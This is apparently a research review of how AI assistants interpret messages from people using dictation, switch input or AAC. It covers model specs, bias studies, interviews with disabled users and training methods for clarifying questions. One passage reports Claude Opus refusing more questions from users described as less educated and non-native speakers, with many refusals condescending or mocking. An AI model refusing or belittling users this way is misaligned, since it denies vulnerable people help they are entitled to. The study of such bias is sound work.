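OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. These documents discuss when to ask and when to guess, but mostly for vague requests rather than text that dictation or switch input has altered.

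The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (listed in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Guidelines are the weakest of the Spec's instructions. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025), a model may set a guideline aside because of contextual cues or the user's history, even if the user hasn't told it to. That flexibility suits switch users, because if the context or history shows that someone types slowly, an assistant could ask them fewer open questions without an explicit instruction.

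The October 2025 version gives "clean up my desktop" as an example of a request that a model might misunderstand, deleting every file when the person only wanted them organised. OpenAI tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the decision rule, since it directs questions to assumptions that would change the outcome if they were wrong. It doesn't specify how much effort a question is worth.

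In that version, OpenAI also tells models not to follow an instruction they suspect is mistaken, which could cover a sentence that is missing a "not". It also tells them to consider the time between messages when judging whether the user has changed the subject. That cue could mislead an assistant about a switch user, whose ten-word correction may arrive six minutes after the original request. The assistant should not treat the correction as a new topic just because it took so long.

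OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can handle situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update includes a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want.

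Under the changes described in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, they should cover the possible readings where they can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. They should use what they know about the user, but not let it override the details of a request. For example, an assistant that remembers someone usually has physiotherapy on Tuesday shouldn't change "Thursday" to "Tuesday" for that reason.

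OpenAI warns about two opposite mistakes in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in situations they did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If a dictated email tells a clinic that the person can do mornings, but every other clue suggests they can't, sending it as written would be the first mistake, and changing "can" to "can't" without telling them would be the second. The assistant can avoid both by asking a short question or stating its assumption before it sends the email.

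Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and so teaching little about difficult cases. This would be a particular weakness for assistive technology, where the hardest messages are fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. An example of the assistant spotting an obvious typo wouldn't help much with these.

In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for models that take actions. According to the company's release notes, a model should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible approaches, keep irreversible actions to a minimum and tell the user about them. The October 2025 version gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that call for extra care.

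The October 2026 update lowered the principle on controlling side effects from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus judged it to make no practical difference. Being able to say "don't ask before emailing my sister" helps someone who finds every selection tiring. But a misheard instruction could remove a protection the person wanted, which is another reason to check such instructions before saving them.

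Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which relies more on judgement than on detailed rules, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want Claude to change its content, so doing that would be too liberal. The second example is also a good guide for an assistant that expands an AAC user's notes into an email.

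Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. That is a sensible starting point, but an assistant has to consider both how likely an interpretation is and how much harm acting on it could do if it's wrong. In the recipe example, "I can eat nuts" is the most plausible reading at 79%, but a 21% chance of a nut allergy is far too high to ignore.

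The constitution says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that failing to help usually has a downside even when it is justified. An unnecessary question is a small failure of this kind for a typist but a much larger one for a switch user.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but they think rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. Confirmation before an irreversible action seems to be such a case. A blind person who knows that the assistant will always check before sending an email can listen less closely to ordinary replies. If the assistant used its own judgement each time, the person would have to listen closely in case it had already sent one. Judgement suits minor ambiguities better, because a rule to always ask would produce too many questions.

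OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 Model Spec mentioned voice conversation as part of its guidance on formatting and delivery. That guidance covers how a model should speak but doesn't address what it should do when it may have misheard a word. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has since retired most of its detailed style guidance.

In their examples of misinterpretation, both companies also assume that the text is what the person meant to write. "Clean up my desktop" is vague, and "a word that means happy" can be read too literally, but neither contains a wrong word. Both companies could add a few examples of damaged text to their guidance, such as a dictated request with a missing negation or a two-word answer from a switch user. An example in which the right response is a numbered list of options would be especially useful, because a model told only to "ask" may write an open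 question.

Published rules also describe only what a developer wants. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Whether models ask when they should

The available tests suggest that one way models can fail is by not detecting an ambiguity. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, AskEase misread the request for leading zeros despite its instructions to ask. Such instructions don't help if the model identifies only one possible meaning.

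In other cases, a model detects its own uncertainty but doesn't act on it, as Bila and colleagues found in their block-building experiment. This failure may be easier to address in the application than in the model. The application could weigh the model's confidence against the harm a mistake could do, and require confirmation when the risk is too high. It could also use the person's typing speed, if they agree to share it, to estimate how much effort answering a question would take. Neither step helps when the model has high confidence in a wrong interpretation, as may well happen with "I can do mornings". For actions that can't be undone, the application should therefore ask for confirmation however high the model's confidence is.

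Asking too often is also a failure. A test that counts only the times an assistant should have asked but didn't would give the best score to one that questions every message, which would exhaust a switch user. Researchers could instead add up the time each person spends answering questions and correcting mistakes, along with the harm from mistakes that nobody corrected. By that measure, the same behaviour could score well for a fast typist and poorly for someone who writes 1.7 words a minute.

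## What the assistant concludes about the person

An assistant can understand a request and still draw a false conclusion about the person who wrote it. Each of these invented messages could lead to one.

| What arrives | Tempting conclusion | Another explanation | Possible bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| move physio to thu | The person is annoyed | Each letter takes several seconds to select | An apology, or a cold reply |
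| Can I reschedual my apointment? | The person reads poorly | A screen reader pronounced both words normally | A simplified answer that leaves out details |
| Heading level 2 Opening hours link Book online | The person is careless | They copied a log of their screen reader's speech | A request to tidy the text and send it again |
| I I I can't can't do Thursday | The person is panicking | They stutter, and dictation wrote down the repetitions | Crisis advice instead of another date |

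Nobody has measured how often assistants make these mistakes. But small changes in how a message looks can change the advice a model gives, and some models have given worse answers when told the user had little education.

### Medical advice and untidy text

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 questions about cancer care and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways without changing the medical facts. Some changes imitated untidy typing, some made the language more uncertain or colourful, and others swapped or removed the patient's gender. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered every version three times. The researchers checked whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or have something like a lab test.

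Models sometimes change their advice even when the question stays the same, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed when the question was altered. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home. In the last column, "wrongly" means clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed either way | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home wrongly |
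|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions. That overstates the increase, because the average of about 7 points includes changes in both directions. Advice to stay at home increased by an average of 4.6 points.

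The lowercase result matters most for assistive technology because switch users often leave out capitals to save effort. Removing capitals hardly affected models identifying voice commands, but it made models answering patients' questions more likely to tell a sick person to stay at home. Overall accuracy on those questions did not change, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this.

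The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 written cases, some presented as conversations. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the format, and lowercase text by 6.3 to 7.7.

It is less clear that the models were judging the patient. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness and warn against expecting any one change to shift advice in a consistent direction. Their best evidence that the models judged the person concerns gender. They removed every gender marker, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found that the quality of care differed between patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women.

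The typos and extra spaces were meant to imitate patients with limited English or little technical skill, not people who use assistive technology. The models are also old now. Still, Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the same kinds of changes did not affect human clinicians in follow-up work, so untidy text doesn't have to cause this problem.

### Education, fluency and tone

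In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking. All three models were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker.

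When a biography described the user as a less educated, non-native speaker, Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one refusal, it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were partly caricatures, and their experiment didn't test whether models assume that someone who misspells a word is poorly educated. But models do guess personal traits from style. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult 90% of the time, and its confidence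 across all three answers averaged 88%. Claude Fable 5 made the same mistake 8% of the time.

Reminding the models that people adjust their style to their audience helped two of them but not the three weakest. The three texts show that a model's confidence is a poor reason to trust its guess about a writer, but they are too few to establish how common such errors are.

Less fluent requests can also get worse answers without any judgement about the person. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open models. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21. Some of the less fluent requests contained less detail, which may explain part of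 the difference.

The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they mirrored weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This could be a problem for an AAC user who sends notes and asks for a formal letter, because they may want the letter to be nothing like the notes.

A short command without "please" seems to do little harm to an assistant's accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones. The rude versions contained insults, such as "If you're not completely clueless, answer this", unlike a switch user's message. The more useful comparison is between the polite versions and the neutral ones, which contained only the question. Politeness raised accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points and lowered it for two of the models.

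Insults and threats sometimes had larger effects. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with them. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) similarly found that very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT and Llama models on some humanities questions but had no significant effect on Gemini.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor measure of how a model treats someone, because a correct answer can still come with a cold or patronising explanation. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), polite and rude prompts led to almost equally accurate answers, but the rude ones used about 12% fewer tokens. If a model also gives shorter answers to terse messages, a switch user might get less help because they wrote less.

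None of these experiments tested people who use assistive technology or isolated the features of their messages.

### When the prompt names a disability

Telling an assistant about a disability could correct a false impression, but it might also introduce bias. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to 234 ordinary questions with their answers to 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability. One ordinary question was how parents can support "children's education at home", and another version asked the same about "children with vision impairments".

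Another language model scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The disability version scored at least 5% lower in 49% of pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Questions about speech impairments did worst, at 48% across all models. Some mistakes were basic, such as recommending captions to blind people or a screen reader to people with hearing impairments.

These percentages are the share of pairs in which the disability version did worse, not the size of the drop. They don't show how often it did better, and questions about a particular disability may be harder to answer. The questions were also usually about the disability itself, so the results can't show what happens when a blind person mentions their screen reader and then asks about train times.

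A model may also guess other things about a person who mentions a disability. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), eight models were asked to infer demographic traits from disability-related questions. They did so in up to 97% of cases, although the questions gave them little basis. Excessive praise is another risk. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT compared two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often added overly positive remarks to that résumé while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

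### What disabled people tell their assistants

The interviews by Taheri and colleagues show how 12 disabled adults deal with these problems. Eleven regularly used assistive technology, and eight reported more than one kind of disability. The researchers asked what they had told assistants about disability, what the assistants had done with that information, and what control they wanted.

When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six participants first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. One had told ChatGPT that they used a wheelchair so it would suggest accessible outings, but had never named their condition. Another mentioned an anxiety disorder when asking for feedback on their writing, but saw no reason to mention it when formatting a bibliography.

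Participants named a diagnosis when the task was medical or when they expected it to save them a long explanation. Naming it didn't always help. One person with spinal muscular atrophy, who cannot stand, named the condition while researching a medication and was still warned not to stand up too quickly.

Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mainly because it needed the information and would not judge them. Three told assistants less than they would tell someone they trusted because of the company that stores the data. One of them said that having a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter made it easier to be cautious. People who depend more on the assistant may feel they have less choice.

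**Memory.** Seven participants liked having an assistant remember their disability or details about their body. Taheri and colleagues argue that for people who type slowly, memory is an accessibility feature and not just a convenience. But stored facts also came up where they didn't belong:

- One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested drinking water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap.
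- The same person asked about dinner with a friend and was told that the restaurant didn't suit their diet.
- Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as theirs.

Assistants also disregarded physical limitations that five participants had told them about, usually by assuming that the participants had non-disabled bodies. One participant had described their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. When they later felt unwell, the assistant suggested getting up for a walk. A writing assistant changed another participant's description of themselves from an author "with" multiple sclerosis to one "despite having" it, which the participant found insulting. Four participants reported no disability-related failures.

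Some assistants seemed to infer a disability without being told. One blind participant thought ChatGPT had inferred theirs from the transcripts they uploaded. Taheri and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked. About a third of the users had health information stored. Many people may therefore not know what their assistant has concluded about them.

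With only 12 participants, these counts show the range of experiences but not how common each one is. The interviewer also suggested some of the ideas about control, so participants' interest in them is weaker evidence than an unprompted request.

### What Taheri and colleagues propose

Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants act on a stated need without asking for the diagnosis behind it. If someone says "I can't climb stairs", the assistant should remember that for as long as it applies and check later suggestions against it. It should use stored facts only where they are relevant, and say when it is using one so the person can easily correct it.

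They also say that assistants should not ask people about disability. Nobody in the interviews suggested asking, and one participant was uncomfortable with profiling questions. However, another said they would have answered if asked, so the 12 interviews are a weak basis for a universal rule. The proposal is more convincing as a default, because the assistant seldom needs the answer. It can still ask "Tuesday's visit only?" or "Would numbered choices help?", since neither question is about disability.

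If an assistant does infer a disability or an access need, Taheri and colleagues want it to show the inference and let the person confirm, correct or delete it. That is much better than keeping a hidden label, but being told "You appear to have a motor impairment" could be upsetting whether or not it is true. By saying "I'll offer numbered choices so you can type less", the assistant can explain what will change without guessing why the person might want it.

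### Three ways to adapt

An assistant could adapt to a person's input channel based on the text itself, a guess about disability, or what the person tells it.

| Policy | Response to "physio tue to thu not am" | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt silently to the text | Accept the shorthand and offer short choices | A fast typist spends a few extra seconds |
| Infer a disability | Assume a motor impairment and change later answers | The person has to notice and correct a label they never gave |
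| Rely on what the user says | Offer short choices only after the person asks for them | A switch user keeps getting open questions until they explain |

Guessing a disability from a short message is usually a mistake because many other people write short messages too. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 users types with a switch, that all of them write very briefly, and that 10% of everyone else does too. The chance that someone who writes very briefly uses a switch is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%. Even if the message also contains an error that is 50 times as likely from a switch user, the chance rises only to about 33%.

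Accepting short messages works for all of these people, whatever their reason for writing them. The same is true of spelling mistakes and missing capitals. The noisy-channel formula from earlier makes the point more precisely:

P(received | meant, channel, diagnosis) ≈ P(received | meant, channel)

Once the assistant knows what errors tend to appear in someone's text, knowing the person's diagnosis barely helps it work out what they meant to write. For example, "The doctor checked my site" is evidence of dictation, and the assistant can correct "site" to "sight" without deciding whether the writer is blind.

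Dysarthria strongly affects how many errors a speech recogniser makes, but error rates vary widely even among people with severe dysarthria. A person's earlier messages and corrections are therefore a better guide than the name of their condition.

A disability can also affect what someone is likely to ask for, and here too an assistant can usually interpret the request correctly if the person has stated the need. For example, to take "blended Christmas dinner" literally, the assistant has to know that the person eats only puréed food, but it doesn't have to know why.

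The best argument for inferring a disability is that it spares people from explaining themselves. At the average switch-scanning speed, "I use a switch so I keep it short" takes more than five minutes to write. Some participants were happy for an assistant to infer their disability, and an assistant that waits to be told will fail people who don't realise that an explanation would help.

A wrong inference about a person can take effort to correct. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may move an account to its version for teenagers if it predicts that the user is under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that misidentified adults have to give more personal details to correct the mistake, in some cases official ID or a selfie video. Protecting children may justify that burden, but choosing between a numbered list and an open question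 does not justify an equivalent check for disability.

There is also little research on how inferred traits affect personalised conversations. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the researchers told their model not to speculate about participants, and they call the effects of such inferences an important research gap. They cite earlier work in which inferences from personal data led to stereotyping.

Silent adaptation has limits too, because an assistant that sees only short messages can't tell whether an open question would take someone ten seconds or five minutes to answer. It may also shorten its answers when it shouldn't. A switch user who writes four words might want a detailed answer, since reading it takes much less effort than asking a follow-up question. An assistant should therefore accept shorthand from everyone but not shorten or simplify its own answers unless the person asks.

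When someone asks for a different style, the assistant can keep what it says separate from how it says it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested a version of this. A model first wrote an answer without considering who was asking, then changed only the style to suit a high school student or someone with a PhD. This made the answers noticeably easier or harder to read while keeping bias low. Telling the model to adapt its style in a single step increased bias.

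A sensible default is to tolerate errors without comment, act on what people say they need, and avoid guessing at diagnoses. For lasting changes, the application could offer everyone settings such as "use numbered choices" or "check names before sending", each taking only one or two selections. People who don't want an account or stored memories could keep these settings on their own device, as Taheri and colleagues suggest.

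An assistant should tolerate repeated words without ignoring real distress. "I I can't can't do Thursday" is probably about a date. "I I can't can't do this any more" could be about a difficult form or about suicide, and the repetition is little help in telling which. The assistant should read the message as it would without the repetition and, if the rest of the conversation doesn't make the meaning clear, ask whether the person is safe.

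## How better interpretation could be trained

Telling an assistant to watch for mistakes is easy but often doesn't work. Jung and Choi's general warning about recognition errors didn't help the models that received it, and AskEase misread a request despite its instructions to ask questions. Developers can instead train models on messages like the ones disabled people send, or reward the models for handling such messages well.

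| Method | What the model receives | What it learns to produce | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial damage | Clean text that software has altered | The right answer to the clean text | The damage doesn't resemble real errors |
| Real speech | Recordings of disabled speakers | The words they said | Recognition of ordinary speech gets worse |
| Personal adaptation | One person's speech | That person's words | It helps only that person, who has to supply the data |
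| Rewards for useful questions | An unclear request from a simulated user | The right result with few questions | The model always guesses or always asks |
| Information at run time | A request with a note about the user's situation | A reply that suits the situation | The model ignores the note |

### Artificially damaged text

Hu and colleagues tried to use training to reduce some of the losses they had measured with HIVE. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the clean questions, kept the correct answers, and trained the same model to give those answers to the altered versions of the questions.

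They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big grids of numbers. To each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A higher rank lets the add-on change the model more.

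The table shows accuracy on versions of the questions that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean text | Casual speech | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Strong setting (high rank, fast learning) | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Weak setting (low rank, slow learning) | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |

The strong setting closed the gap between clean text and casual speech mainly by making the model worse at clean text. The weak setting nearly preserved accuracy on clean text but did not improve performance on speech. Hu and colleagues also tried penalising the model's attention to fillers, which didn't help either.

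This is good evidence against a quick fix, but not against training in general. The experiment used one small model and a few settings of one method. It trained the model only on answers the model could already give, with no examples of a better model working out a difficult message. A developer could include damaged messages throughout training, use far more of them and adjust the whole model.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, had somewhat better results with LoRA and, for larger models, a similar method. They trained four models on about 123,000 instructions, varying the share they damaged from none to all. They damaged instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. After training entirely on damaged instructions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6% on a general-knowledge test with clean instructions, compared with 78.1% after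 training on clean ones. When the test instructions were damaged, the scores were 72.8% and 71.4% respectively. The 8B version gained only 0.2 percentage points on clean instructions and 0.5 on damaged ones.

These gains are small, and some models did no better on some tests. The trained models still failed when an important word was missing or wrong. Alajrami and colleagues damaged only the instruction, not the material it applied to. A model could often infer the task from that material, but someone who writes "physio tue to thu not am" provides none.

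Artificial errors work better when they imitate errors from a particular source. In *MEDSAGE*, Binici, Kashyap and colleagues (2024) wanted models to summarise doctor-patient conversations from imperfect transcripts. They measured how often a speech recogniser substituted, inserted and deleted words, then marked places in clean transcripts for the same kinds of error at the same rates. They gave a language model examples of real errors, such as "took a Tylenol" becoming "shook tie-and-all", and had it write similar ones in the marked places.

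Adding these imitation transcripts to the training data raised the score for medical terms by 7.2% to 16.4% across three models, compared with no training. Training on clean transcripts alone raised it by 2.6% for one model and lowered it for the other two. Asking a language model to clean up the transcripts first lowered the score for all three.

Random errors were a poor substitute for real recogniser errors. Llama-3-8B's summaries scored 16.99 for medical terms on real transcripts from one recogniser, 17.35 on the imitation transcripts and only 11.24 on randomly damaged ones. Binici and colleagues also found that recognisers differ in their mix of errors, so a model trained on one recogniser's errors may be less prepared for another's.

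*Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey of methods for correcting transcripts, lists other ways to create realistic recognition errors, including swapping in homophones and using a weaker recogniser. For switch access, a simulator could press the switch one row late on a particular letter grid, drop optional words or choose the next prediction in the list. These errors should be more realistic than random typing errors, but developers would still need real messages to learn how often each mistake is still there when the person presses "send".

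### Real speech from disabled people

Recordings of disabled speakers contain errors that a simulation may miss. In *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025) used more than 900,000 utterances from 1,246 people with speech impairments. They converted a small Google language model, Gemma 2B, into a speech recogniser and tested it on 200 other speakers.

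Training on ordinary speech alone gave a word error rate of 70.9% on disordered speech. Adding disordered speech reduced it to 50.4% and barely changed the error rate on ordinary speech. But when the researchers continued the same kind of training with disordered speech alone, the rate on disordered speech rose to 57.1%.

They had more success with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and learns from a score, called a reward. The reward combined the word error rate (WER) with a score for meaning preservation (MP) from another language model, which had learned to imitate human judgements:

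Reward = MP + ln(1 − WER)

Suppose one transcript gets 40% of the words wrong but keeps the meaning, so MP is 1 and the reward is 1 + ln(0.6), or about 0.49. Another gets only 20% wrong but loses a "not", so MP is 0 and the reward is ln(0.8), or about −0.22. The first transcript should get the higher reward, and does, because it keeps the meaning.

This training reduced the word error rate from 50.4% to 42.6% and raised the meaning score from 48.2 to 55.7. A reward based only on word errors gave a slightly lower error rate, 41.0%, but a meaning score of 50.4. The model trained with that reward transcribed "are you comfortable?" as "are you going to school?", while the one trained with the combined reward wrote "are you comfortable with it?" A speech and language pathologist compared 220 transcripts from each version and also found fewer severe errors with the combined reward.

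The improvement came with a rise in the error rate on ordinary speech, from 17.2% to 22.0%. Nagpal and colleagues also say that their system does not outperform existing recognisers. Its most useful part here is the reward, which a developer could adapt for assistants by comparing the assistant's interpretation with what the person meant.

Better recognition can also make correction more effective. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (Tienkamp, 2026) reports that adding synthetic speech to the training data reduced errors by an average of 8%. A language model then removed another 21% to 26% of errors from the trained recognisers, but only 10% from untrained ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a language model can't recover a message if too little of it survives.

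### Adapting to one person

A system that serves one person can learn the patterns in that person's speech. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, helped build one for himself. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) used LoRA to train Whisper on a few hundred of Condado's utterances. The large version's word error rate fell from 30% to 12% on 100 new utterances.

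LoRA made this possible on an ordinary personal computer, but it may not give the best accuracy. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), Whisper had an error rate above 100% for one speaker. Training the whole model on 1.4 hours of that person's speech reduced the rate to 15.8%, and using all the available data, including corrections the speaker made while using the system, reduced it to 9.7%. Training the whole model consistently worked better than LoRA, which is another reason not to treat HIVE's result as final.

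*Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026) cites research on Dutch dysarthric speech in which about ten minutes of a person's audio substantially reduced recognition errors. Needing so little audio matters because recording can be tiring, and someone whose speech is changing because of ALS may need to record again.

An assistant could adapt to a person's text by using their corrections. Each correction, such as "sight not site", pairs what the assistant received with what the person meant. A small personal add-on could learn from these pairs, though a short list of common errors would be easier to inspect and change. Neither should replace words automatically, because the person may sometimes mean "site", as in a building site.

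### Rewards for useful questions

Training usually rewards a model for its next reply, which encourages guessing because a complete answer looks more helpful than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for how the rest of the conversation turns out. During training, a second language model simulates the user for a few more turns. The reward combines task success with a rating for interactivity, minus a penalty for length.

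CollabLLM did 18.5% better than the best comparison models on writing, coding and mathematics tasks with simulated users. In a trial with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Telling the untrained model to ask questions helped a little with simulated users, but it slowed people down in the trial because the model often asked unnecessary questions.

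CollabLLM also asked too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. The length penalty counts the words a user writes much like the words they read, although writing takes a switch user far more effort than reading.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) shows most clearly how hard it is to find a balance. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables, and some of the questions left out a detail such as the year. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

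| Version | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Told to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

The first reward depends on when the model asks for clarification. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an unclear question, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an unclear question or for asking about a clear one. The second reward depends on what the model asks, and measures how much the user's reply increases the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the right answer. "Which year?" scores higher than "Could you provide more context?" because the reply to it resolves the ambiguity.

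Even the best version would annoy many switch users, because most of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. About 16 of every 100 questions in this collection are unclear, and the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of those and 22 of the clear ones. Li and colleagues also warn that models trained this way may treat people unevenly if their phrasing differs from what the annotators considered clear. An annotator unfamiliar with AAC might label every telegraphic message as unclear, which would teach the model to ask for clarification from the people who find it hardest to answer.

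Other reward schemes can teach a model to ask too little or too much. In one training run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the model stopped asking a second question and ended up answering after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering too early but only 1 for a wrong final answer. That makes sense for questions with details deliberately removed, but a model trained only on such questions could learn to ask every time.

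Two details from other studies would help with this training. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) favours a direct answer whenever asking leads to an equally good result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions that the user can answer. For a person who dictates, that should rule out "Did you say can or can't?", because the dictation software could confuse the two words again in the reply.

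### Information supplied at run time

One fixed balance between asking and guessing can't suit both a fast typist and a switch user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the model the costs along with each request. It can guess, answer several readings or ask, and its reward is:

Reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the answer

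Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. α is the penalty for asking a question, and β is the penalty for each word. Suppose a guess averages 80 points for accuracy, while asking or covering both readings would score 100. Covering both takes 100 extra words, and β is 0.1.

| Choice | Typist (α = 5) | Switch user (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 80 | 80 |
| Ask | 95 | 70 |
| Answer both readings | 90 | 90 |

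The model should ask the typist which reading they meant, but answer both readings for the switch user. These values are illustrative and count only the extra words. The application could raise β for someone who finds long answers tiring to listen to.

Models did not use these penalties properly when given them only in a prompt, even when told to reason about them. After training, they used them properly and adapted to penalties they had not seen before. An application could therefore adjust how often an assistant asks questions without knowing anyone's diagnosis. However, the formula applies the same penalty to every question, so it would need a smaller one for numbered choices than for open questions. Berant and colleagues also leave open how to find the right penalties for each person.

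Developers could train a model on requests with notes about the input channel, such as "dictated" or "the recogniser also considered can't". Some training examples should have a missing or wrong note, because people switch input methods and applications make mistakes. Otherwise, the model might rely on the note more than the message.

### Keeping real differences in meaning

A model that learns to ignore errors may also learn to ignore words that matter. Suppose a developer fills the training data with lost negations so that the model learns to notice them. In the recipe example, making that error five times as common raised the chance that "I can eat nuts" meant "can't" from 21% to 57%. A model trained on such data would too often doubt people who can eat nuts.

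The developer can include many errors in the training data but should then correct for how often they actually occur. Training should also include pairs of examples in which the same words mean different things in different conversations, and pairs in which changing one word should change the answer.

Another problem is that human raters can prefer whichever reply is more fluent, and AI judges may do the same. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that also made several unrequested changes to the text, and the other asked what the user wanted. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the code, which turned out to be wrong.

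A rater who sees only an AAC user's notes and two draft emails may choose the more polished draft, even if it adds an apology the user never intended. Raters should see what the user meant to say. Ideally, the user would choose, since only they know whether a draft sounds like them.

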